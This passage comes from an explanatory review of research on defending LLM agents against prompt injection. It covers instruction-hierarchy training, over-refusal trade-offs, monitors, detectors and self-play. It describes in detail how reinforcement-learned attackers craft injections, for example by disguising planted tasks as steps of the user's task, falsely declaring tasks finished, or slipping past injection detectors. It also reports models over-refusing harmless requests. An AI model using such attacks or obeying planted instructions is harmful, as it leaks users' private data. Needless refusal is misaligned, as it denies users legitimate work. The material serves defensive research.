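| OpenAI's internal injection test (static attacks) | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
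| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains extended to attacks absent from training, such as fake system messages inside a user's message, and to conversations that a Python program couldn't grade. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

On the internal injection test, whose attacks resemble the one OpenAI demonstrated on Atlas, the model went from failing more than half the time to a perfect score. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that mixes injections with other conflicts, it gained only three points. The internal test is static, so it can't detect further differences once a model scores perfectly. Outsiders also can't inspect its attacks. Guo and colleagues report only robustness for both tests, so the results don't show how often the model still finished the user's task.

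The training made the model somewhat worse to talk to. Its chat win rate fell by five points on questions meant to represent real ChatGPT use, and its preference score fell by six. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both drops in a table headed "No capability regressions". That heading fits the table's science and mathematics scores, but people who use an assistant mostly for conversation would probably care more about the chat and preference scores.

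Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only some kinds of task. Higher scores are better in every column, including over-refusal, which measures how well the model handles harmless requests.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal tests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without anti-over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
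| Multi-constraint and input-conditioned only | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the anti-over-refusal tasks, the model became more robust and safer by these measures, but much less helpful. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen this version. The third version also lacked those tasks but over-refused less than the second. This suggests that much of the over-refusal came from the single-constraint tasks, where refusing is often enough to succeed.

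### Human attackers and a trained one

The strongest test of GPT-5-Mini-R used people who could revise their attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs, and had each attack ten combinations of a model and a type of IH-Challenge task. In addition to base pay, everyone who succeeded on a combination shared a bounty, usually $510. This gave workers a reason to try hard on difficult combinations and to keep successful attacks to themselves.

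Some of them attacked GPT-5-Mini-R while it was protected by an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations of the hierarchy. If the monitor caught a violation, the attack failed. The "predicted" row below comes from applying the formula for repeated independent attempts to the average number of attempts.

| | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R | GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor |
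|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 | 43 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Predicted success rate per task | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Actual success rate per task | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |

Very few individual attacks on GPT-5-Mini-R succeeded, but attackers who kept trying succeeded on about one task in nine. Training cut the success rate per attempt by nearly three quarters and the rate per task by about two thirds, even though the attackers made more attempts on the trained model.

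The formula predicts too many successes, most clearly for GPT-5-Mini-R, probably because the tasks differ in difficulty, as they did in CAISI's tests. An average success rate of 0.4% could mean that every task gives way once in 250 attempts. It could also mean that one task in 25 gives way a tenth of the time and the rest never do. After 52 attempts, attackers would have broken 19% of the tasks in the first case but only 4% in the second. Variation in the number of attempts has a similar effect. (The small gap in the last column may be due to rounding, since a per-attempt rate anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% would appear as 0.2%.)

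These people attacked the model directly in their own messages, so they didn't have to hide an instruction in an email and wait for an agent to read it. An attack typically succeeded if the model leaked a PIN or broke a format rule. The test is good evidence about persistence, but we can't infer much from it about how often injections succeed against an agent.

Guo and colleagues then trained an attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights they kept fixed. They started with a version of GPT-5 that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and rewarded it whenever the grading program found a violation. The attacker's success rate started low but gradually rose on all three kinds of conflict task they tried.

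This can happen even after successful defensive training. GPT-5-Mini-R had trained against an attacker that started each case from scratch and had a limited number of tests. The new attacker's weights changed as it learned, so a trick that worked on one task could help it with the next, while the defender could no longer adapt. A low success rate does not protect the defender for long, because the attacker learns from any success, and even rare ones can have a large effect on its training. Under GRPO's scoring formula, for example, a single success in a group of eight would score about +2.6, compared with −0.4 for each failure.

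The output monitor slowed the attacker on all three kinds of task. Adding such safeguards to GPT-5-Mini-R had made it only slightly more robust to static attacks and noticeably less capable. A developer relying on static tests might therefore have dropped a safeguard that helps against attackers that learn. Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker and the defender at the same time, and suspect that this would need rewards a program can check, since otherwise both models might drift from the actual goal.

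### Reasoning about which instruction wins

Researchers at Ohio State University, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI had already tried a similar approach on open models. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out, before answering, how the user's request relates to the system message. Their data set, VerIH, has 7,192 examples with rules that a program can check. In half of them, a language model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting.

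Reinforcement learning on these examples considerably improved Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Its score on a separate benchmark of conflicting instructions rose from 46.5% with only a prompt telling it to reason about conflicts to 63.5% after training. The success rate of TensorTrust injections fell from 49% to 33%. For the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most of the benchmark gain came from the prompt, which raised the score from 71.1% to 91.0%. Training added only another 1.5 points, but it cut successful injections from 11.8% to 6.8%.

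Training raised the success rate of injections against one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, from 39.5% to 57.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The same model's score on legitimate TensorTrust requests rose from 33% to 72%, so some of its earlier resistance to injections may have been a general failure to follow instructions, as with the weak agents in AgentDojo.

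Zheng and colleagues' comparisons of training methods are also relevant to IH-Challenge. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning gave Qwen3-8B about the same score on conflicts (62–66%) as reinforcement learning, but lowered its general knowledge test score from 81% to between 68% and 78%. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their agents. When Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning during training, the model accepted only 78% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 98% for the full method. Training without conflicting examples gave a conflict score of 54%, so general practice at following rules accounts for only part of the gain.

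Guo and colleagues criticise VerIH because its attacks are fixed, many of its tasks are hard for reasons other than the conflict, and it is more likely to cause over-refusal. The first criticism is true. The claim about over-refusal has less support, since Qwen3-8B's acceptance of harmless requests fell by less than two points, and Guo and colleagues report no direct comparison of models trained on the two data sets. Both groups trained mainly on text conflicts, and VerIH has only two levels, system and user.

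### From text conflicts to tools

*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, tests whether models that obey system messages also resist planted instructions. In some of its 2,323 conflict cases, the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In the others, the user makes an ordinary request and a tool result contains a planted instruction. Some of the tool cases involve simulated agents for coding, shopping and health support that must choose their own tool calls.

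Across 32 model configurations, compliance averaged 84.6% in system-user conflicts but 69.6% in user-tool conflicts. The two scores were strongly correlated (r = 0.83), with some large exceptions. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% in system-user conflicts and 61.2% in user-tool conflicts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in system-user conflicts and 100% in user-tool conflicts.

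This correlation is weak evidence that training carries over, because a developer that trains its models carefully on one kind of conflict probably also trains them on the other. The before-and-after results for GPT-5-Mini-R are more direct evidence, since the starting model was the same, but the gain on tool attacks was 56 points on one test and three on another.

McCauley and colleagues also found that resistance depended heavily on the type of planted instruction. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 49.8% of instructions about the format of the answer, such as a change of language. This pattern fits the view of Ye and colleagues that current defences mostly learn to recognise requests that look like attacks rather than to identify where requests came from. McCauley and colleagues could not rule out that the pattern also reflects separate safety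 training against harmful actions.

A high score on disclosure therefore doesn't mean that private data is safe. GPT-4o passed 99.6% of the disclosure cases involving tools, yet it was the model that complied with Rahman and Kim's disguised requests. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of attacks, even among static tests. GPT-5 Mini, the starting point for IH-Challenge, scored 86.8% on McCauley and colleagues' tool conflicts at its medium reasoning setting, but 44% on OpenAI's internal test.

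Warnings in the system message helped some models far more than others. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised average compliance in the tool cases from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's reasoning version rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. The Grok model could evidently apply the ranking when told to, but often did not by default.

McCauley and colleagues checked whether models were passing by refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 passes from the tool cases, a judge model rated 79% of the users' tasks as fully completed and another 17% as substantially completed. But the attacks came from fixed templates and every case had only one user request, so the benchmark cannot measure resistance to an attacker who adapts or to an instruction that takes effect only after a later request. They also did not test GPT-5-Mini-R. Because OpenAI has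 released IH-Challenge, other researchers could train an open model on it and measure both kinds of conflict before and after, which would test the carry-over much more directly.

Agents also receive instructions from sources that don't fit well into four roles, such as other agents and files that describe how to do a task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that a small, fixed set of role labels is too limited for these sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training models to enforce five levels of instruction priority, with a loss that reflects how serious each violation is.

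More levels would not settle every case, because a text's authority can depend on the task. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system whose assistant is instructed to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decision arrives as a tool result, but the assistant should follow it because a higher-ranking instruction gives it authority. A document that merely purports to contain such a decision has no authority. Under Wallace and colleagues' assumption that instructions in tool results never count, the assistant would ignore both. They acknowledged in 2024 that the treatment of conflicting instructions needed refinement.

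## Automated attackers and the training data they produce

Most of the defences described so far train the model on planted text from templates, or on attacks by a model whose weights stay fixed. Developers can also train the attacker. With reinforcement learning, a small language model can learn to write injections that work on a particular target, then produce thousands of them. Researchers built three recent systems of this kind, RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject, to test defences. He et al. studied whether such attacks also make good training data, and found that an attacker's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks are for training.

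### How an attacker learns

The attacker model receives a goal, such as having an agent forward tax documents to a certain address, and writes a group of candidate injections. Software places each candidate in a tool result, runs the target agent and checks whether the agent carried out the goal. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Training the attacker requires only the outcome of each run, not the target's weights.

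GRPO scores the candidates with the same formula it uses for defenders, A = (r − μ)/σ. In a group of eight with two successes, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training on these scores updates the attacker, which then writes a new group.

If a share p of the group succeeds, each success scores √((1 − p)/p), so rare successes count for more. But the attacker learns nothing from a group with no successes. If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of working, 92% of groups of eight will contain no success, and this rises to 99% if the chance is 0.1%.

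A new attacker facing a well-defended model is in roughly this position. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special defence, but stayed near zero against defended models even after long training.

### When nearly every attempt fails

Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer trains an attacker against two models at once, the defended model and an easy one. If the two count equally, an injection that fools both gets a reward of 1 and an injection that fools only one gets ½. The attacker first learns what works on the easy model, and some of this also works on the defended one. Training on the easy model first and switching later worked less well, because the attacker had already become too specialised. Wen and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the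 starting model, since an attacker has no other skills worth preserving.

On 100 held-out goals from InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o, 98% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. Handwritten attacks never exceeded 3% on these models. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its table contradicts this. The attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B also succeeded 99% of the time against the 70B version, which it had never encountered. Transfer between unrelated models was less consistent. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% against GPT-5.

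InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when Wen and colleagues gave these models the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, they completed it only 63% and 40% of the time, so the attack achieved most of what the agents were able to do.

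Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, train against the defended model alone and change the learning rule instead. They found that when plain GRPO does stumble on a success, it copies that injection so eagerly that it stops exploring. PISmith therefore adds a bonus for varied wording, which applies only when variety falls below a set level and is largest when successes are rare. It also multiplies the score of each success by

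γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − μ)/0.5

whenever the mean reward μ is below 0.5. In the group of eight with two successes, γ is 3, so each success scores 5.2 instead of 1.73, while the failures stay at −0.58.

Yin and colleagues trained this attacker, PISmith, on 100 question-answering examples and tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of text tasks. A single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case. RL-Hammer's rates were 48% for a single attempt and 70% for ten, and plain GRPO's were 5% and 13%. Removing the bonus for variety lowered PISmith's single-attempt rate to 9%, and removing the multiplier lowered it to 57%.

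Yin and colleagues helped PISmith's attacker by including the user's request in its prompt, since someone sending a malicious email usually wouldn't know that request. They also instructed the attacker to present the planted task as a newly required step in the user's own task, much like the disguise that fooled GPT-4o in Rahman and Kim's experiment. RL-Hammer and plain GRPO got the same prompt, so it can't explain why PISmith outperformed those two methods.

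On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and the cases equally difficult, the ten-attempt rate would be 94%, so the cases evidently varied a lot in difficulty, and the ten attempts may also have been too similar. Training the attacker on more varied agent tasks raised these rates to 52% and 75%.

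*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which trains an attacker model and gives it partial credit for failed injections. GPT-4o-mini compares each candidate injection with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more promising. This estimate becomes part of the reward, so two failed injections can get different scores. The attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters, and AutoInject trains it separately on each case, with up to 260 attempts. The results are therefore success rates per case after many attempts.

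On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24% and 2% for the best template. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it succeeded in 22% of a set of especially hard cases, while the best template succeeded in 3%. Training the attacker helped more against the more resistant target. In the banking setting, AutoInject succeeded in 37% of cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 17% when the attacker wrote candidates without learning or partial credit. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 98% and 91%.

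AutoInject also rewards the attacker when the agent completes the user's task, which gives the user less reason to suspect anything is wrong. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack and 80% without one. AutoInject could try each case up to 260 times and keep the best result, so this difference doesn't show that the attacks improved the agent.

### Does a stronger attacker make better training data?

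He et al. ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against undefended versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 560 training cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks. Each case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. They saved every injection that worked, then used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train the two models to resist those injections.

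They tested the trained models on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks that were not in the training data. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers around each role's text. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive attacks, in which one language model keeps rewriting the injection while another judges how close each version came to succeeding, for up to about 250 attempts per case. The worst case in the table is the highest of the three attack success rates. The last column gives results for PIPETTE's own attacker, which He and colleagues designed after seeing the other results.

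| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases broken, Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Training cases broken, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Worst case after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst case after supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Worst case after reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
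| Worst case after supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training cases and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the model's worst-case attack success rate was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave worse results on Llama with both training methods. It gave a better result only with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, where the worst-case rate was 12.5%, compared with 15% for RL-Hammer's data.

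Each of the 40 test cases is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of these gaps are tiny. PISmith's data led to eight more successful attacks in the first comparison, one or two more in the Llama comparisons, and one fewer in the exception. The Llama results are also weak evidence about the effect of attacker strength, because the two attackers were almost equally successful on Llama. That leaves Qwen3-4B, where one training method produced a large gap and the other a gap of one attack in the opposite direction. The large gap, 19 successes against 11, falls slightly short of conventional statistical significance if we treat the two results as independent samples. He and colleagues conclude only that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data. Their results support this, but they don't show that stronger attackers generally produce worse data.

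### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues think the reason is mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on a few strategies and keeps rewording them. A reward of 0 or 1 encourages this because the hundredth variation on a trick gets the same reward as the first. The success rate rises as the attacker applies the trick to more tasks, but each attack exposes the same weakness in the defender.

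Wen and colleagues had already noticed this in RL-Hammer. A training run tended to settle on a single pattern that worked for many goals, such as wrapping the request in polite phrases, though different random seeds led to different patterns. They tried rewarding the attacker for diversity. When they penalised shared words, the attacker varied its capitalisation and phrasing. When they penalised similar meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. This lowered a judge model's similarity rating from 0.96 to 0.01, but when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they saw that the core strategy was unchanged. PISmith's bonus also concerns wording, and it shrinks once the attacker begins to succeed.

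PIPETTE tries to measure strategies directly. A small language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar vectors. PIPETTE then looks for 32 basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the descriptions, by minimising

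½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

X contains the description vectors, D contains the vectors for the basic strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt descriptions. The second, weighted by α, penalises using many strategies for one description. One entry in the resulting dictionary covers injections that falsely state that the user's task is finished, and another covers injections that present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

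For each new injection, another language model rates how fully the most relevant entries explain it. He and colleagues convert this rating into an explainability score, ES, which is near 1 for a familiar strategy and near 0 for a new one. The reward for new strategies is

r_cov = s × (1 − ES),

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. Without s, the attacker could earn the reward by writing strange text that doesn't work.

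Suppose one of the two successes in the group of eight uses a familiar strategy (ES = 1) and the other uses an entirely new one (ES = 0). PIPETTE normalises the success and novelty rewards separately and gives novelty half the weight of success. The new injection scores 1.73 + 0.5 × 2.65 = 3.05, the familiar one scores 1.73 − 0.5 × 0.38 = 1.54, and each failure scores −0.77. These scores leave out a small reward for correct formatting. Every 25 training steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary to include newly found strategies, so the attacker can't keep earning the novelty bonus by repeating one of them.

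He and colleagues used the same score to check for mode collapse in the older attackers. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at successive stages of training and measured how well each one explained ChatInject, which none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its later dictionaries should explain more of ChatInject than its earlier ones. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two stages. PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

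This fits the mode collapse explanation, but nobody has checked the model's ratings against human judgments, and PIPETTE's attacker had trained on the same kind of rating. The better evidence is that PIPETTE's data gave the lowest worst case with both training methods on both models. PIPETTE also collected the most injections, however, and the attackers differed in how many candidates they sampled per case. A comparison with an equally large data set, collected with the novelty reward switched off, would have isolated the effect of variety. (OpenAI's GPT-Red tackles the same problem differently, by training its attacker against many defenders at once.)

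### Correcting the defender token by token

The basic reward for PIPETTE's defender is r_def = u × (1 − a), where u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and a is 1 if it completes the attacker's. An agent that forwards the tax documents and one that stops at the suspicious email without finishing the summary both earn 0, although the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

PIPETTE makes two additions. The defender learns to write out two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to instruct it, and whether every tool call it plans serves the user's request. A judge model rewards it for making these checks. PIPETTE also adjusts the score of each token. After the defender has written an action, the same model calculates how likely each token would have been if it had read a note telling it to ignore the planted text (z⁺), and how likely if the note had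 told it to obey (z⁻). The comparison is

r_tok(y_j) = log [ π_θ(y_j | H′_t, z⁺, y_{<j}) / π_θ(y_j | H′_t, z⁻, y_{<j}) ],

where y_j is the token, y_{<j} is the part of the action before it, and H′_t is the input with the planted text.

Suppose the defender starts to call the send function, and the function's name has a probability of 0.01 after the note to ignore the planted text and 0.6 after the note to obey it. This gives log(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. PIPETTE limits the value to between −2 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.1, so the token loses 0.2 points. A word in the summary that is twice as likely after the first note gains about 0.07. (The actual formula first subtracts the average over the batch.) These adjustments are small compared with scores such as +1.73 for the whole run, but they distinguish the tokens that served the user from those that served the attacker. The two notes share a format,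 so any effect of the format should largely cancel out.

SecOPD's token scores train the defender to reason as if there had been no attack, whereas PIPETTE's defender learns to look for the attack and mention it. Mentioning the attack should make the defender's reasoning more useful to monitoring software, although He and colleagues did not test that.

On Qwen3-4B, the basic reward alone cut ChatInject's attack success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. The written checks lowered it to 2.4%, and the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The checks mainly helped the agent complete its tasks under attack, raising utility from 45% to 57%. The token scores raised benign utility from 61% to 65%, slightly above the undefended model's 62%. That gain is only four of the test's 97 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the token scores preserved utility.

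### Defenders under adaptive search

He and colleagues then ran the two adaptive searches against three PIPETTE-trained models. The table below shows the searches' success rates per case, after up to 250 attempts with TAP and 248 with the genetic search. The last column shows the share of user tasks that the agent completed during the genetic search.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search | Utility under attack |
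|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

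OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on the instruction hierarchy, but the genetic search still broke 37 of its 40 cases. After PIPETTE's training, the search broke only 4, a difference too large to be explained by chance. On Qwen3.6-27B, it broke 12 cases with SecOPD and 2 with PIPETTE. This result also adds to the evidence on SecOPD, whose agents Peng and colleagues had tested only with a static attack. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign on Llama is much weaker evidence, with five successful attacks against one. Llama's attack success rate was low before any defence, probably partly because it is a weak agent that completed only a third of the users' tasks.

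The agent may still be vulnerable despite the zero for Llama under TAP. If the true success rate were 7% and the cases were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 40 cases. And the cases are not really independent. They cover only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten Slack cases share one, so a defender that happens to handle that goal well can add ten successful defenses to its score.

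He and colleagues chose cases in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes the set harder than a random sample from AgentDojo, and they describe it as a stress test rather than an estimate of the overall success rate. The set could also miss cases that Qwen3-4B resisted but another model would not. The attacker goals were also partly familiar, since AgentDyn shares general-purpose tools with AgentDojo and some of its attackers have similar goals, such as transferring money to their account.

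The attackers were also fairly weak. Both searches used one 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections and another to judge them, while the largest defender had 27 billion parameters. A more capable writer or more attempts might well find more injections that work. He and colleagues didn't train RL-Hammer, PISmith or AutoInject against the finished defenders. In that kind of test, Guo and colleagues' attacker kept improving against GPT-5-Mini-R. PIPETTE trains only once, on attacks against the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that first appear in the trained defender.

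All these results come from PIPETTE's developers, who also ran the rival defences. They measured SecOPD's benign utility on AgentDojo at 84.5%, whereas Peng and colleagues had reported 90.7%. PIPETTE scored 92.8% in the same tests, close to the undefended model's 93.8%. The two measurements of SecOPD differ by 6.2 points, which is large relative to its apparent 8.3-point disadvantage against PIPETTE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

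### Defences outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put software around it. He et al. compared PIPETTE with seven defences of this kind, using five static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases. The results below are averages for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
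| Spotlighting | Puts delimiters around tool results | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after tool results | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the user's request masked | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading untrusted text | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
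| PIPETTE | Training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The detectors show why measuring utility under attack matters. When one of them flags a tool result, it discards the whole result, including the information the user wanted. ChatInject succeeded 0.2% of the time against PromptGuard, compared with 1.4% against PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16% of the users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 58% with PIPETTE. An attacker could exploit this to stop the agent from working.

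Static attacks probably make the detectors look better than they are. In Yin and colleagues' text tasks, a standard template succeeded against PIGuard 22% of the time, while PISmith succeeded in 82% of single attempts. The corresponding rates were 25% and 89% against PromptGuard, and 12% and 52% against DataSentinel. DataSentinel was the most resistant of the three, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about a quarter. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, barely changed PISmith's success rate (91% with it, 92% without). Wen and colleagues trained a version of RL-Hammer with an extra reward for escaping detection. Four detectors caught none of its injections, which still worked 97% of the time.

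CaMeL has a stronger basis for its low attack success rate. One model writes a plan, in a language similar to Python, from the user's request alone. Another model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. Because the plan is fixed in advance, planted text can't add a step to it, however persuasive the wording. It might still corrupt the information a step uses, such as an account number. The design also makes tasks hard for an agent when the next step depends on what it reads. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr think this makes it too inflexible for many uses.

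The comparison by He and colleagues may be unfair to CaMeL in two ways. They did not run adaptive searches against it, so they didn't test its resistance to persuasive wording, which should be its main advantage over a trained model. The 21-point gap in utility under attack also doesn't come from CaMeL's losses alone. CaMeL's completion rate on users' tasks was seven points below the undefended agent's, while PIPETTE's was 13 points above it, partly because training had made the underlying model better at the work. A developer could presumably run a PIPETTE-trained model inside CaMeL and get some of both benefits, but He and colleagues didn't try this.

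While testing AutoInject, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted. This disrupted AgentDojo's tests, which are designed for agents that proceed immediately, but it led them to suggest another possible defence, training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. An assistant that asked before sending tax documents to a new address would give its user a chance to stop the leak, though one that asked before every email would be of little use.

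## Training attacker and defender together, up to a production model

PIPETTE trains its defender only once, after its attacker has finished learning. In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defender earns one when it resists the injection and finishes the user's task. Each therefore keeps facing an opponent that has adapted to it. Go programs similarly reached a superhuman level by playing against themselves. Researchers at Google have tried self-play on small browser agents. OpenAI has used it on a much larger scale to produce training attacks for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026.

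### Two models learning in a browser

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play method called ARLAS. The agents worked in BrowserGym, a set of web tasks that presents each page as simplified text. The agent's prompt contained invented personal details, such as an address and a password. At every step, the attacker read the task and the page and wrote an injection. Software inserted the injection at a random line of the page, and the agent then chose an action. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco. The attacker added a notice asking for a technical support report, and the agent typed the user's name and email address into it.

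An episode could end in three ways:

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks a personal detail | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task without a leak | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or uses up its five steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose in the last row. That row is useful because the agent loses as much by giving up as by leaking the password, so it can't do well by refusing to act.

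Small models rarely succeed in either role at first, so both began by imitating successful episodes from larger models. They then learned by GRPO. A known problem with self-play is that it can go round in circles: the agent learns to resist one trick, the attacker switches to another, and the agent forgets how to resist the first. ARLAS therefore saves every version of the attacker. If θ stands for the agent's weights and φ_j for the attacker saved at iteration j, the aims at iteration i are

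agent: max_θ (1/i) Σ_{j=1…i} E[R_agent(θ, φ_j)]

attacker: max_φ E[R_attacker(θ_i, φ)],

where R is the reward and E the average over episodes. The agent practises equally against all of its past opponents. The attacker practises only against the newest agent, so it gains nothing from tricks that fool only older versions.

The training worked roughly as intended for Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, on browser tasks that were not in the training set. Later versions of the agent leaked less and completed more tasks against any given attacker. But when Wang and colleagues paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, the attack success rate rose over time, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. The averaging in the first formula may partly explain this, since by iteration 15 only about one episode in fifteen uses the newest attacker.

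The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo. Gemma's attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, and its task completion rate rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. Qwen3 14B's attack success rate fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. Both models were weak agents and hard to hijack from the start, so the benchmark left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the saved attackers are critical, because a version of ARLAS without them had an attack success rate of 6.6%. However, SPAG, an older self-play method they adapted for comparison, also trains only against the latest attacker, and it matched ARLAS at 5.4%.

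The attacks grew more varied during training, as measured by the average distance between their embeddings. This is weak evidence of new strategies, since RL-Hammer did well on a similar measure just by adding irrelevant questions.

### Attacks that appear in the screenshot

Many browser agents use both a screenshot and a text description of the page. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends ARLAS to such agents and calls the result DMAST. The attacker writes a piece of HTML, such as a fake error box with a field for an email address, and software inserts it into the live page. The screenshot and the text both come from this altered page, so they are consistent.

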